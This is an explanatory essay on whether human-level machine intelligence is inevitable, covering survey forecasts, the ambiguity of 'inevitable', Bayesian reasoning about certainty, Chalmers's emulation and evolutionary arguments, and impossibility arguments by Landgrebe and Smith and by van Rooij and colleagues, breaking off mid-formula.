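# Is Human-Level Machine Intelligence Inevitable? Reasoning About Technologies Predicted Without a Date or a Method

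## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Human-level machine intelligence, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can. Some people who expect such a machine also make the inevitability claim, which is that someone will certainly build one eventually, whatever anyone chooses now. They often cannot give a date, and many cannot describe a method either. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, although nobody then had a design for one.

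People give different reasons for thinking that human-level machine intelligence is inevitable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Others argue that such a machine would be too valuable for everyone to leave alone, or that if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. Some of these arguments draw on technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive in a largely fixed order whatever people choose. These people all use the word "inevitable", but they mean several different things by it.

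### Where to set the bar

Two groups of researchers have defined "high-level machine intelligence" quite differently. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online edition of a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, defines it as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine, or answered "never". AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, counts only a system that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that matched the average accountant, lawyer and translator, at ten times their wages, could meet the first definition but would fail the second.

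AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers expect this decades later than machines that can do "every task", even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks. In the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, they gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching the "every task" milestone by 2042 and full automation of labor by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap, though differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and only about one in ten of those invited had replied, so neither year deserves much weight as a forecast. The gap still shows why a predicted date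 should be quoted with its definition.

If the definition of human-level machine intelligence is loose enough to include existing systems, whether it will arrive is no longer in question. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3 per cent said such a system already exists. "Nearly all the intellectual work that humans can do" is a stricter definition than "most professions" but looser than "every task better and more cheaply", because it leaves out price and manual work.

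### Five claims in the same words

A person who calls human-level machine intelligence inevitable may mean any of the following:

- It is physically possible: the laws of nature permit it, whether or not anyone knows how to build it.
- Someone will probably build it some day.
- Someone will certainly build it some day.
- Someone will build it by a given year.
- Someone will build it whatever anyone chooses.

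Each of these can be true while the next one down is false. For example, a couple's attic might have a high enough roof and strong enough joists to be turned into a bedroom. The conversion is possible, but the couple are in their eighties and already have two spare rooms, so they will probably never do it.

A couple with savings and a third child on the way would probably convert the same attic, but it isn't certain, because one of them may lose a job or they may move house. Even if it were certain, because they would stay, the money could not run out, and nothing would change their minds, they might still have no builder. A neighbour who bet that the room would be ready by 2028 could then lose the bet, even though the conversion was certain to happen eventually.

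Finally, suppose a builder finishes the room in the autumn of 2028, so the neighbour's forecast was correct. The couple could still have cancelled in any week of that year, and then there would have been no bedroom. The room was not inevitable, because its completion depended on their wanting it.

A forecaster may be very sure that people will build a machine because she is very sure they will choose to. Her forecast depends on their choices, so it gives them no reason to think those choices make no difference. To call the machine inevitable is to claim that it will certainly be built whatever people choose, without saying when. A dated forecast implies neither certainty nor independence from choice unless the forecaster adds them. In its 2023 survey round, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Their answers therefore don't give the probability that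 it will, or show what would happen if governments decided to stop the work.

### From "some day" to "now"

Calling a technology inevitable sets no date, so the claim covers the whole future of humanity, and almost anything will happen in that much time. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) makes this point about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any human, but it applies equally to human-level ones. Human extinction is also inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics.

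Because "inevitable" is vague, its meaning can shift during an argument. There is a respectable argument that machines will outdo brains in the very long run. Samuel Butler, the English novelist, noticed in 1863 that machines were improving faster than people were, and evolution, which produced the brain, cannot plan ahead or easily undo a bad design as an engineer can. A listener agrees that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, and concludes that machine intelligence is inevitable. Later in the conversation, "inevitable" is taken to mean "on its way", and then to mean that holding back is futile and people may as well build such machines today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that because one will die some day, one may as well die today.

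We can infer almost nothing about the next ten years from what will happen within a million. An event that nobody can prevent may also be well worth postponing, as most people think death is, because the extra years are valuable in themselves and leave time to prepare.

In a more careful version of this reasoning, the directors of an AI company might argue that if they stop, a rival will finish the same machine within five years, so stopping would change only who owns it. The conclusion follows if the premise is true. But the premise is about what particular rivals will do within five years, and no argument about the distant future can establish that.

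To remedy this, Borretti proposes attaching a number of years to the word and writing "n-inevitable". Someone who says that AGI is inevitable then has to say whether it is 5-inevitable, 50-inevitable or 5,000-inevitable. A larger number makes the claim weaker and changes which evidence is relevant. How much money the leading companies have and how fast their systems are improving matter for a five-year claim. Their current products hardly matter for a five-thousand-year claim, which depends mainly on what physics permits and whether a technical civilisation survives.

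Borretti argues that "5-inevitable" is false of AGI and "10-inevitable" is false of superintelligence, mainly because the work is so expensive, and so few companies and people can advance it, that governments could stop them. This argument is about the near term and does not refute the very long-run claim, which Borretti grants may be true. Specifying a number of years also fixes only one problem with the word "inevitable". A speaker who says "5-inevitable" may still mean certain or merely likely, and may or may not mean that nobody could prevent it.

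### What certainty commits a person to

Taken literally, calling something certain means giving it a probability of 1, a much stronger commitment than 95 per cent.

The difference appears when evidence comes in. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, a person multiplies her earlier odds by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident that someone will some day build the machine, which means odds of 19 to 1. She then learns something ten times as likely if nobody ever builds it as if somebody does. This might be that a worldwide ban has already held for a century, or it might be strong evidence that brains depend on a process no machine can reproduce. Her odds drop to 1.9 to 1, or about 66 per cent. A second, independent finding of the same strength lowers them to 0.19 to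 1, or about 16 per cent.

Someone who starts out assigning a probability of 1 to the technology's arrival assigns zero to "never." A finding that multiplies the odds of "never" by ten leaves them at zero, so no number of such findings will change her estimate.

| Confidence at the start | After one such finding | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 16% | 2% |
| 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
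| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same commitment has the odd implication that staking one's house to win a penny is a good bet, since at 100 per cent there is no chance of losing. At 95 per cent, a fair bet would be to stake 19 pounds to win 1.

An undated claim has a second protection against evidence, because it has no deadline to miss. If somebody predicts human-level machine intelligence by 2035 and the year ends without it, the prediction has failed. If they predict only that it will come some day, each year without it is compatible with its arrival in a later one, so the passage of time can never refute the claim. It can lower the confidence of anyone who started with a probability below 1, but no finding can weaken the belief of someone who is certain.

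Most people who say "certainly" presumably mean only that they are very confident, which a number such as 95 or 99 per cent would express better. The number also affects what they do next, because someone who gives "never" a probability of zero has no reason to consider how it might come about. Borretti sees this among people who work on AI safety, who look for ways to make superintelligence go well but do not consider preventing it because they take its arrival as given. It is debatable whether this describes most of them, but even a one-in-twenty chance that superintelligence never arrives is reason enough to consider how that could happen.

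Dated probabilities avoid both problems. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He leaves the other 25 per cent for later dates or never, partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything". He expects AGI sooner than many researchers do, but he has not called it inevitable.

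### What machines can do at the end of 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI systems do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes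 more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, while people still set the higher-level direction of research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that tests like METR's overstate what the systems can do, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show them handling much shorter tasks in real research work. OpenAI has nonetheless announced an "AGI era", a description that others dispute. No machine yet does every task better and more cheaply than people.

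### The four steps

Anyone who claims that human-level machine intelligence is inevitable needs four things to be true.

Human-level machine intelligence can be inevitable only if it is possible. Few researchers deny that it is, and in a Cybernews poll only 3.9 per cent thought that nobody could ever build AGI. The poll was small and informal, but it is far easier to find sceptics who doubt a
predicted date than sceptics who think AGI is impossible.

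Calling human-level machine intelligence inevitable means claiming that it is possible and that someone will eventually build it. The second claim does not follow from the first. Many possible things will never be made, because nobody has the interest or money, or because the people who might have made them died first. Someone who calls this machine inevitable needs a reason to think it will not be one of them.

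The claimant must also be able to know all this without knowing how to build the machine. In the same poll, 52.4 per cent of the researchers said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 66 per cent said that it exists already or will arrive within five years. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18 per cent gave both answers. Presumably, most of that group expect AGI within five years even though they think it depends on a discovery nobody has made yet. They may be right, but they need to explain how anyone can know this.

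Calling human-level machine intelligence inevitable can mean that nobody will stop its development, either because those with the power to stop it won't want to or because those who want to will fail. It can also mean that nobody could stop it, even if they tried. The first meaning is enough for a confident forecast, but only the second supports the claim that the technology will be built whatever anyone chooses.

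Three of these steps concern the world, and the chance that all three hold is the product of their probabilities. The fourth, knowing without a method, concerns the person making the claim and limits how confident she can reasonably be in the other three. Suppose she thinks the machine is 95 per cent likely to be possible, 95 per cent likely not to be stopped for good if it is possible, and 95 per cent likely to be built if both of those hold. The probability that someone builds it is then about 86 per cent, which leaves roughly a one in seven chance that nobody ever does.

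## The argument from the human brain

People who think human-level machine intelligence is possible usually argue that human-level intelligence already exists. Billions of human brains do the intellectual work that the machine would have to do, and as far as anyone can tell they consist of ordinary matter obeying ordinary physical laws. A brain is therefore an existence proof, a known example showing that a thing of that kind can exist, and no one has ever found such an example for perpetual-motion machines.

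The human brain shows only that some arrangement of matter can think as well as a human, which few people doubt. The claim about machines needs further premises, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplies them in two arguments, one about copying the brain and one about evolution.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) concludes from each argument that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "before long" to mean within centuries, and "absent defeaters" to mean barring catastrophes, bans and loss of interest. This timescale is cautious by the standards of the field. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, had predicted human-level machines by 2030. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see one within three decades, though he put the chance of one before 2100 at over one half.

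### Copying the brain

The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

To emulate a brain is to simulate what goes on inside it closely enough to reproduce, roughly, how its owner behaves.

In the first premise, a machine is any complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. The heart and the kidneys are machines in this sense, and Chalmers sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. If he is right, human-level intelligence is physically possible, and so is a second system that works the same way, though it doesn't follow that anyone could make one.

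Chalmers supports the second premise in two ways. First, he argues that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, so it can simulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. This makes emulation possible in principle, but it doesn't limit how large a computer might be needed. Simulating every particle in a brain might take more time or computing power than anyone could ever supply. Second, he points out that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. This trend is a reason to expect emulation on a practical scale, but that forecast could be wrong even if the brain is a machine.

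According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to a journal symposium on Chalmers's article, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Plotnitsky also thinks the brain may be too complex to emulate within the time allowed. In his reply to critics, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers expects that by the end of this century people will have very good simulations of individual brain cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They address the worry about complexity more than the worry about physics, but an emulation needs only enough detail to get the behaviour right, which may be far less than every particle.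 Others have since tried to prove that nobody can build human-level machine intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from the complexity of the brain, and Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue from the amount of computation needed to learn to behave like a human.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces human behaviour and Chalmers counts a system as intelligent if it behaves as intelligently as a human.

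The premises establish only that people will be able to build the machine, but the conclusion is that they will build it. Chalmers closes the gap by stipulating that people will use a capacity if they have enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. That is true almost by definition, so the phrase "absent defeaters" covers all the uncertainty about whether anyone will want to build the machine or be free to.

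Unusually, this argument doesn't require the builders to understand intelligence. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designers of such a machine would need a complete psychology of themselves. Chalmers replied that people could build a brute-force emulation first and develop the theory later by experimenting on it. A scribe can copy a page in a language he can't read if he can tell the letters from the stains. Emulators would likewise have to know which details of a neuron matter.

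### Repeating what evolution did

The evolutionary argument is shorter. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can do it too, before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without aiming at it, so intelligence can arise without an intelligent designer. People can aim at it and plan ahead, which evolution cannot do, so Chalmers infers that they should be able to produce it much faster. To exclude divine help or extraordinary luck, he suggests adding that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who suspects that luck played a large part will now reject the first.

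*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two readings of the argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not terribly difficult, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some method. This relies on optimism about engineers, about whom the history of life offers no evidence. In the second, people would run evolution again inside a computer, breeding programs and keeping the most intelligent. Because this reading specifies a method, one can estimate how much computation it would take.

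Shulman and Bostrom estimate, erring on the high side, that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive in the world's animals at any time. An extremely simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations a second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than real time. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10³⁷ calculations a second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the neuron model is.

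When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer could perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate would raise 10¹⁶ to roughly 10³¹, which is only the bottom of the estimated range for rerunning evolution. An engineer could avoid much of the waste, because most natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. A plain rerun of evolution is thus possible in principle but far out of practical reach, and they doubt that the reduction would be large enough to make it practical.

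### Must a thinking machine be a computer?

Both arguments start from a living brain, which shows only that some physical system can think, not that a digital computer can. A computer follows a procedure one step at a time, and a brain might depend on something that no such procedure can reproduce.

The philosopher J.R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match the human mind. He relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statement, and he showed how to construct such a statement. Lucas thought that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true. If so, the mathematician can do something the system cannot, and the same holds for every such system a machine could apply.

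The argument is weakest where it claims that she can see that the statement is true, because she knows this only if she knows that the system is consistent. She may well know that a short list of axioms in a textbook is consistent. But a formal system that captured her own reasoning might be as complicated as her brain, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds no reason to think that she could tell whether such a system was consistent. She could therefore be a machine that cannot prove its own Gödel statement, as the theorem requires.

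The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. He argued that people would never rely on rules of inference they found dubious, so they could check the axioms and rules of their own system one by one and satisfy themselves that it was sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Chalmers objects that a simulated brain has no list of axioms to check. It takes in a statement, computes, and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can rewrite any such process as axioms and rules, but those rules may be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

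Penrose had a second argument, which Chalmers found much harder to answer and thinks most commentators missed. Suppose I learn that I am a certain formal system. I know that I am sound, so I know that the system is sound, and that it stays sound when I add the true statement that I am that system. I can therefore see that the Gödel statement of this enlarged system is true. But I am now the enlarged system, and Gödel proved that it cannot prove that statement. This is a contradiction, so I can't have been the original system.

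Chalmers, drawing on a suggestion from Daryl McCullough, blames a different assumption, that I know I am sound. He shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction even if I am not a machine. Suppose a reasoner can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and keep track of her own beliefs. Gödel's method lets us construct a statement, G, that is true exactly when she does not believe it. If she believed G, she would know that she believed it, but she would also infer from G that she did not, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She can work this out herself and conclude that if she is consistent, she does not believe G, which makes G true. If she is also completely certain that she is consistent, she has to accept G, and so contradicts herself. A person may be sound, but she cannot be completely certain of it, and without that certainty Penrose's contradiction disappears.

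Even if Penrose were right, human-level machines could still be possible. He thinks that brains exploit processes no computer can simulate, perhaps at the level of quantum gravity, but he accepts that these processes are physical. Engineers who understood them could presumably build them into a machine. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, takes Penrose to mean that nobody can construct an artificial mind "without new physics". A need for new physics would make the machine much harder to build and would rule out everything now running in a data centre. It would also undermine the emulation argument for digital computers, because the second premise would be false of them, but it would not undermine the broader conclusion that people can build some artificial system with human-level intelligence.

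The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected in 1972 that human intelligence does not consist of following explicit rules. A good driver doesn't consult a list of instructions before changing gear, and usually could not write one. Much of what people know is tacit skill like this, which programmers will leave out if they try to write human knowledge down as rules. Dreyfus may have been right about the programs of his day, but Chalmers replies that the objection applies only to machines that manipulate symbols by rule, and that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another sort of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. Engineers can build such networks, and the language models of 2026 are examples. They acquire their skills through training rather than from a programmer's list of rules.

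At the symposium, Francis Heylighen argued that a brain is inseparable from its environment, and Susan Greenfield argued that it does not compute at all and that wisdom and understanding require consciousness. Chalmers answers Heylighen that if intelligence requires a body and contact with others, engineers can give the machine a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings as well. This would take more work, but it does not undermine the argument.

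### Behaviour and understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made a different kind of objection. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the book to work out which characters to copy in reply. His answers are excellent, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer also only manipulates symbols, so giving the right replies does not mean it understands anything. By the same reasoning, a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind.

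This threatens the third premise of the emulation argument if "intelligence" includes understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoids the problem by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. A machine that wrote sound contracts and discovered new drugs would change the world whether or not it understood what it was doing. This report also defines human-level machine intelligence by the work a machine can do, so such a machine could be possible even if Searle is completely right.

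Chalmers also thinks Searle is wrong, because he believes a system that copies the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would have a mind too. The argument that human-level machine intelligence is possible does not depend on this. But we would need an answer to Searle to know whether the machine could suffer or deserve a vote, and the appeal to behaviour does not provide one.

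Both of Chalmers's arguments would fail if the brain were not mechanical. René Descartes held that a non-physical mind acts on the body. If something non-physical helps to produce human behaviour, and people can neither copy nor create it, then human-level machine intelligence may be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects neurons in a way that nobody could imitate. He doesn't regard the question as settled, because so much about the brain and consciousness remains unknown.

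### How hard was it for evolution?

The evolutionary argument assumes that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Our own existence may not show this, even though intelligence did evolve on Earth.

A reporter who interviewed only lottery winners would learn nothing about the odds of winning, and we are in a similar position when we ask how likely intelligence was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both universes, everyone who wonders how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. The observation "intelligence evolved here" therefore has a probability of 1 in each case, so by Bayes' rule a person who thought the two universes equally likely should still think so.

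Not everyone accepts this. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people and know nothing else. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence that many people exist, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Applied to evolution, the second assumption makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely that intelligence is easy to evolve as that it is hard, which would settle the matter with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are. Many people find that hard to accept, and philosophers have not agreed on which assumption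 is right.

Octopuses provide evidence that does not depend on this dispute. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Since then octopuses have independently evolved large brains, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants have also evolved these traits independently. We would be here to ask the question even if octopuses were stupid, so their cleverness is evidence that this much intelligence is not hard to evolve. But the worm already had neurons, and evolving those may have been the unlikely step. Octopus brains may also be impossible to scale up to human-level intelligence, as chess programs are, and no animal outside the human family has reached that level.

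The timing of evolution suggests more difficulty. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence took about as long to appear on Earth as the Sun will allow life to last. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet, and there is no obvious reason why the time it usually takes should match the life of a star. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, so most planets run out of time and the few that produce intelligence tend to do so late. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls a step "hard" if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. In his model, the time left over at the end is roughly the planet's habitable lifetime divided by one more than the number of hard steps. If the Earth supports life for 5.5 billion years and one billion remain, there were four or five hard steps.

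Biologists and others still disagree about this. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, analysed the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence, and found that the expected time for such transitions probably exceeds the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many powers of ten. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, complex life had to wait for the Earth's surface to become habitable for it, and humans appeared soon after conditions allowed. They do not claim to have refuted Carter. One reason to keep his model, given in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, is that it gives a simple explanation of why we see no sign of intelligent life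 elsewhere.

For an engineer, it matters when the hard steps occurred. Several of the usual candidates, including the origin of life and of complex cells, came long before brains, and an electronic computer needs neither. Carter's model also spreads the hard steps out over time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Evolution may therefore have needed enormous luck to produce a worm with neurons but comparatively little after that. The early luck would hardly matter to someone building a machine, unless the neuron itself was the unlikely step and engineers have missed something essential in how it works.

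The emulation argument avoids this difficulty because someone could copy a finished brain without knowing how unlikely it was to evolve. Partly for this reason, Chalmers relies mainly on the emulation argument and gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

The arguments from emulation and artificial evolution together support the conclusion more strongly than either does alone, but both assume that the brain is mechanical. Suppose a person is 95 per cent sure of that, and thinks no machine could match a brain that was not. If the brain is mechanical, she gives emulation an 80 per cent chance of working within centuries, and artificial evolution an independent 60 per cent chance. The probability that at least one of them works is then 92 per cent, or about 87 per cent once she allows for her doubt about the brain. Further routes, such as machine learning, could raise that figure, but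 not above 95 per cent.

### What an engineer can learn from a bird

In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain to the birds, bats and insects that "clearly demonstrated the possibility" of heavier-than-air flight before people achieved it. The comparison is good, but it also shows that a natural example settles little.

The human brain shows that matter can think at the human level, so any proof that it cannot must contain a mistake, even if nobody can find it. In the same way, anyone who had watched a goose take off knew that an object heavier than air can fly. But geese don't carry passengers, so their flight would not have refuted a proof that flying machines could never lift a person. Likewise, the existence of brains does not refute a proof that digital computers cannot match a brain, or that the attempt would cost more than the world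 can afford.

The goose was also a poor guide to materials and method. It has feathers and muscle and gets both lift and thrust by flapping, while an airliner has rigid metal wings and separate engines. An engineer who insisted on copying the bird might have spent years trying to make feathers. Emulating the brain is like copying the goose, and human-level machines may well come from some other approach, as Chalmers allows. We can't tell from the brain which approach will work, or whether the systems that companies now sell use it.

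A natural example also doesn't show what a machine version would cost. Geese fly on a diet of grass, but we can't work out the price of a plane ticket to New York from that. Similarly, a brain runs on a few meals a day, so neurons can do human-level thinking cheaply, but a machine might do the same thinking at many times the cost of a human worker. Few people would then have a reason to buy such a machine, even though it would be possible to build.

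The argument also gives no date for human-level machine intelligence. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone flew in an aeroplane, and the birds didn't change in that time. The human brain has been an existence proof for all of human history, so it can't by itself explain why the machine should arrive in this century rather than the twenty-fifth.

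## Attempts to prove that it cannot be built

The human brain shows that matter can think at the human level, but people might still be unable to build a machine that does so. A proof that they cannot would refute the claim that such a machine is inevitable, and two groups of researchers think they have one. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody can describe a system like the brain well enough in mathematics to reproduce it on a computer. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that a machine would need an astronomical amount of computation to learn human-like behavior from examples.

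### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith, an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, accept that brains obey the laws of physics. They deny that anyone can use those laws to work out what a brain will do. Their argument has four premises:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
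3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Chalmers treats emulation as one of several routes to human-level machine intelligence, but Landgrebe and Smith treat it as the only route and argue that it is impossible. They argue that the mathematical problem has no solution, so faster computers would not help. They compare the machine to a perpetual-motion machine, and they think engineers will never build one with even the general intelligence of a crow.

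A "complex" system, in their sense, is more than a complicated one. An airliner's autopilot has a great many parts, but engineers can work out what it will do, so Landgrebe and Smith would call it a "logic system". They list seven properties, any one of which makes a system complex, and they think human intelligence has all of them:

- New kinds of parts or behaviour appear in the system over time.
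- How its parts affect one another depends on which parts they are.
- Several of the fundamental forces of physics shape its behaviour together.
- Averages over its past are a poor guide to its future.
- Energy flows through it and keeps it from settling down.
- Its behaviour depends on its surroundings.
- Tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones, which physicists call chaos.

Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can compute turbulent flow, such as the swirling of water below a weir, even though turbulence is one of the simplest complex systems. A conversation is much more complex, because what someone says next depends on who is speaking, where they are and everything they have said so far, and the next conversation will be different. They conclude that no set of past conversations is a representative sample from which a machine could learn to hold new ones.

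### Impossible, or beyond present mathematics?

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that "nobody can model complex systems" can mean either that nobody knows how to model them with existing mathematics or that no mathematics could ever model them. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim, but Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the first.

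A real proof of impossibility looks quite different. Landgrebe and Smith mention the halting problem, the task of writing a checker that can always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right. The proof covers every checker that anyone will ever write, including those that use mathematics not yet invented.

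Rapaport finds no argument like this in the book. Landgrebe and Smith explain why each existing kind of model fails for complex systems, and add that success would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus. They also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought no such advance would come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists may be wrong about what later mathematicians will do.

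He also notices that Landgrebe and Smith come close to making their third premise true by definition. At one point they describe complex systems as those that nobody can model reliably enough for use in technology. If "complex" means that, the premise is true, but we no longer know whether the brain is complex. The seven properties don't settle this, because a system may have all seven and still be predictable enough for some purposes.

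Rapaport's other main objection is that an imperfect model may be good enough. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. A self-driving car, for example, needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and nobody has to prove that it will never crash.

Chaos is less of an obstacle for the same reason. Landgrebe and Smith object that even an approximate model of a complex system will drift away from reality exponentially fast. Weather models do drift this way, so we can't use them to predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day next April. But a good weather model can still produce a realistic April for Leeds, with about the right amount of rain. An emulation of a woman's brain might likewise soon become useless for predicting what she would say, but it would still be intelligent if it went on talking as sensibly as she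 does.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have answered that their argument never required a perfect model. In their view, nobody can model a complex system exactly enough to be useful, or even explain how a foraging parrot solves a problem it has never met. They say that mathematics captures only regularities, probably because of the biology behind human mathematical ability. Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with thinking, and they reply that the brain's blood supply is full of turbulence and that the brain's electrical activity resembles it.

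This answer weakens their claim. If the limit comes from human biology, it is a limit on what people can discover, and no one has proved where it lies. Our ignorance about parrots is not a proof either. As for turbulence, engineers built airliners without being able to compute every swirl in the turbulent air behind the wings.

The second premise is also doubtful. Evolution produced parrots without a model of a parrot, and engineers train large neural networks whose outputs they can't predict without testing them. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical function, so an intelligent one would be the model they think impossible. But then they have to show that no such function exists, which is much harder than showing that nobody could write it down by hand. They accept that the brain follows physical laws, and if a computer can approximate those laws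 closely enough, as Chalmers believes, at least one such function exists.

### Learning to behave like a human

Van Rooij and colleagues grant much more to their opponents. They assume that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a human is possible in principle. But they argue that finding such a program is intractable, meaning that the time or computing power required grows beyond any practical supply.

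They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a machine to behave like a human. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution, D, of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, *s*, with something a human might do in it, *b*. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A string of *n* zeros and ones describes each situation, so a larger *n* allows for more complicated situations. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia must find a program, A, no longer than some limit K, such that

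Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(*n*).

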